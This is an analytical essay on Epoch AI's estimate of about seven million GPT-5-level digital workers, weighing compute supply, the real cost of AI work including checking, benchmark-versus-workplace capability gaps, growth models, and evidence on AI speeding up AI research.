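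OpenAI's own computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, 7 million digital workers in October 2025 would have become 28 million a year later if the model and the length of its tasks had stayed the same. But the tasks got longer, and by August 2026 long agent sessions dominated the traffic that AI providers served, according to Quilici and colleagues.

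However, Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. The number of digital workers at GPT-5's level could therefore grow much faster than the stock of chips, even if the number running on the newest and largest models grew slowly.

Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the hardware. In Epoch AI's May analysis, Google's token count and an estimate for all providers were both rising about tenfold a year, although neither figure accounts for model size. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, a range that includes the 500 million that GB200 and GB300 chips could supply for the longest requests. If demand is near the top of that range, a company that wanted to deploy millions of digital workers on long tasks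 would have to take chips away from existing customers.

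## What the number contributes to arguments about rapid automation

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people. They would be a tiny share of a world workforce of billions, but would far outnumber the people working at AI companies. The estimate therefore matters differently to arguments about jobs, economic growth and AI research.

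### What an hour of AI work costs

Epoch AI gets its $1 to $10 for an hour's debugging by multiplying the token counts from METR's tasks by the price of GPT-5's output, $10 per million tokens:

100,000 tokens × $10 per million = $1

1,000,000 tokens × $10 per million = $10

An engineer who costs $50 to $100 an hour is then between 5 and 100 times as expensive. But the calculation covers only the output tokens of one attempt. An employer also pays for input tokens, failed attempts and checking. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the chance of success is p, the average cost of a finished task is

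(a + c) ÷ p

Suppose an attempt costs $5 and succeeds half the time, and an engineer on $75 an hour takes ten minutes to check it. Each check costs $12.50, so a finished task costs $35, less than half of what the engineer would charge to do it. If checking takes half an hour, a finished task costs $85, and having the engineer do it is cheaper. Even free tokens would only lower that to $75, so the price of tokens matters little for work that is slow to check.

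The formula also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore pay for several attempts at a task before realizing that the model will never do it. METR also thinks its task times are probably too long, because the people it hired had less context than someone who does similar work every day. An engineer who knows the code might fix the "one-hour" bug in 20 minutes, for $25.

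Supervising an AI's work can cost an employer more than the AI saves. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from data it was given, then sent it about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that the staff member preferred to start from scratch, so an employer would have paid for both the comments and a new article.

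Prices have also changed since 2025. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, both models cost $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, five times the price in Epoch AI's calculation. With the same number of tokens, an hour's task would cost $5 to $50. But Astra can use fewer tokens per completed task, and a company that needs only GPT-5's abilities can buy a cheaper model. The cost argument seems sound for work that is nearly free to check, such as code with good automatic tests, but it is much weaker for work that someone has to read closely.

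### How much of the work AI can do

A low price matters only if the AI can do the task. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The newer measurement uses harder tasks, so the twelvefold increase is only a rough comparison, but AI can clearly do far more software work than it could when Denain and colleagues made their estimate.

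METR warns against concluding that AI can now do most jobs made up of tasks shorter than three days. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. When people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

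Data from inside the AI companies point to a large gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing by 33 would reduce an eight-hour horizon to about 15 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR has also warned of a gap in this direction.

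AI also scores lower on tests of complete pieces of work, though these scores are rising fast. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, about six times as many.

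*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial in which all six models fell short of the standard for an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee hours, so the trial is evidence against AI replacing whole jobs but provides little evidence of how many tasks AI has taken over.

When AI masters a task, the person who used to do it may move on to another part of the job. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions for podcast guests. If Claude became better at this than they are, Epoch AI expects that the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Denain and colleagues suggest how AI could quickly take over the remaining tasks. If millions of digital workers learned on the job and shared what they learned, AI might pick up missing skills much faster than people do. More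 chips would then eventually allow AI to do new kinds of task, as well as more of the tasks it could already do. The 7 million figure shows that there is enough hardware for such a fleet, but the argument also depends on having models that can learn this way.

### Seven million workers in an economy of 3.5 billion

For economic growth, Denain and colleagues concede that 7 million digital workers are "peanuts". They think the number is too small for explosive growth even if AI could fully substitute for people. A simple version of the production function used by Erdil and Besiroglu shows why. Suppose the world has 3.5 billion workers and labor has a share of 0.6, a little below the 0.7 in their example. Adding 7 million workers raises the workforce by 0.2%, and with capital and technology fixed, output rises by

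1.002^0.6 − 1 ≈ 0.12%

Adding 700 million digital workers would raise the workforce by 20% and output by about 12%. If the stock of machines and buildings also grew by 20%, output would rise by 20%.

The calculation assumes that every digital worker can do anything an average human worker can, that there is work for each one, and that no person stops working as a result. It may understate the value of a digital worker, since one that can replace a software engineer produces more than the world's average worker.

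Even a 12% gain would be a one-time increase in output. A year of explosive growth, meaning more than 30%, would require about 1.9 billion extra workers if capital stayed fixed, and a second such year would require an even larger addition. So the growth of the digital workforce matters much more than its size in 2025. The table starts from 7 million digital workers and assumes the number quadruples each year, as OpenAI's computing power roughly did in 2024 and 2025.

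| Year | Digital workers at year's end | Output added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 million | 0.4% |
| 2 | 112 million | 1.4% |
| 3 | 448 million | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.8 billion | 19% |
| 5 | 7.2 billion | 52% |

Growth passes 30% in the fifth year. If the number of digital workers only tripled each year, as Epoch AI now finds OpenAI's spending on computing does, this would happen in the sixth. An error in the starting figure matters less than the other assumptions, since a count four times too high delays the result by only one year. The result depends more on the number continuing to grow for five years and on digital workers fully substituting for human ones, which the evidence from 2026 contradicts.

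If AI can't fully substitute for people, the tasks it can't do may limit total output. A company that can write software a hundred times faster still has to find out what its customers want. Suppose that an economy's output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on its various tasks, so that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. If AI did an unlimited amount of work on half the tasks and people did as much as before on the other half, output would only double. If AI covered nine tenths of the tasks, output would rise tenfold.

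But people whose tasks AI took over could move to other tasks. If they all moved to the remaining half, people could do twice as much work on each of those tasks, and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. With nine tenths automated, it would rise a hundredfold. The limits are therefore weaker than they would be under a fixed division of labor, although displaced workers may need time to retrain, as a programmer would to become a nurse.

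Epoch AI's GATE model is a more elaborate version of this reply. It combines partial automation with investment that responds to the gains, so income from the first automated tasks can pay for chips that help automate more. Its simulations can produce extremely fast growth. The model shows that a large acceleration is possible even if AI can't yet do some tasks, but it can't show that those tasks won't prevent one. Epoch AI notes that GATE has more than forty parameters, and nobody has observed an economy in which AI does half the work, so the values for how strongly the remaining tasks limit output are partly guesses.

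### Will customers pay for the work?

The output example also assumes that somebody has a use for every digital worker. Li and Bye compared their much larger estimate of October 2026 with AI companies' revenue. If 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue was growing about fivefold a year, which would bring it to roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Customers would have to spend about three to five times that amount to buy everything on offer.

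Current prices are unlikely to last. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Emberson found, then a year later the same work would sell for $200 billion to $410 billion. Customers could afford much more of it, but AI companies would have to sell 13 times as much to keep their revenue level. The 13-fold rate may not apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices for equal performance fell unevenly across tasks, by at least a factor of ten in the two years to March 2025.

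Epoch AI expected in its May analysis that a shortage of chips for long agent sessions would raise the price of the best models, while most users switched to smaller ones. A near-term shortage is compatible with a glut by the end of 2027, because Li and Bye include hardware that manufacturers had not yet built. The growth argument depends on whether people find enough new uses for cheaper AI labor. Tenfold growth in token use suggests that they have so far, but tokens used for tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do add less to output than tokens that replace engineering work.

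### Seven million AI researchers

The estimate of seven million digital workers is most striking when compared with total employment at frontier AI labs, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. The digital workers would outnumber these employees by 700 to one. If OpenAI could put all the digital workers to work on AI research, they might find ways to run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers might find further improvements. This feedback loop is called a software intelligence explosion. It requires AI to do the work of AI research, but not every other job in the economy.

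Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overestimate how much 700 times as many researchers would help. A second team that discovers the same algorithm as the first contributes nothing new, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of doing this, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

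Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two of which are spent on training runs that each depend on the result of the one before. The project can't take less than two weeks however many researchers join, so they can make it at most five times faster. Faster chips could shorten the runs, but more chips of the same kind could not.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research labor, the explosion happens as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly, an explosion is still possible but more gradual, provided that the ability to coordinate grows faster than AI technology advances. If that ability grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

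Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He doesn't conclude that such limits will prevent an explosion, and AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, by becoming better at choosing experiments.

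Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which labor and computing power can partly replace each other. With equal weights on the two, it is

pace = (0.5 × C^−0.2 + 0.5 × R^−0.2)^−5

where C is the computing power for experiments and R is the amount of research labor, both relative to today. If C stays at 1 and R grows without limit, the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's. Forethought gives a maximum of about 30.

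Adding 7 million digital workers to 10,000 employees makes R about 700 and raises the pace to about ten times today's. This assumes that each digital worker is the equal of a present employee, which GPT-5 certainly wasn't. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, 400,000 workers would give a pace of 4.6 times today's and 300 million would give 18. The 750-fold range in the number of workers produces only about a fourfold range in the pace, because each additional worker adds less when the experiments must share the same chips. If this formula is even roughly right, a more exact count would add little to the argument about AI research. It would be more useful to know whether the workers can do research at all, and how easily their labor can replace experiments.

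### What has happened to AI research so far

OpenAI's own staff are probably the closest thing to a test of the idea. OpenAI reports that median output-token use among active users in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If each were worth a researcher's day, R would be 4.1, and Forethought's formula would give nearly twice the old pace. An agent's day is probably worth less than that, given how often people had to step in on the longer tasks.

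The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

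The doubling is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

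A small experiment provides similar evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot on one task. It compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

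A doubling casts doubt on the most pessimistic views about how much computing power limits research, though it is far from an intelligence explosion. If research output were the harmonic mean of labor and computing power, for instance, unlimited labor could at most double the pace, and Anthropic would already be close to that limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the speed-up rules out strong versions of the bottleneck argument, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted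 the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the assessment that bears most directly on how much millions of extra researchers could do.
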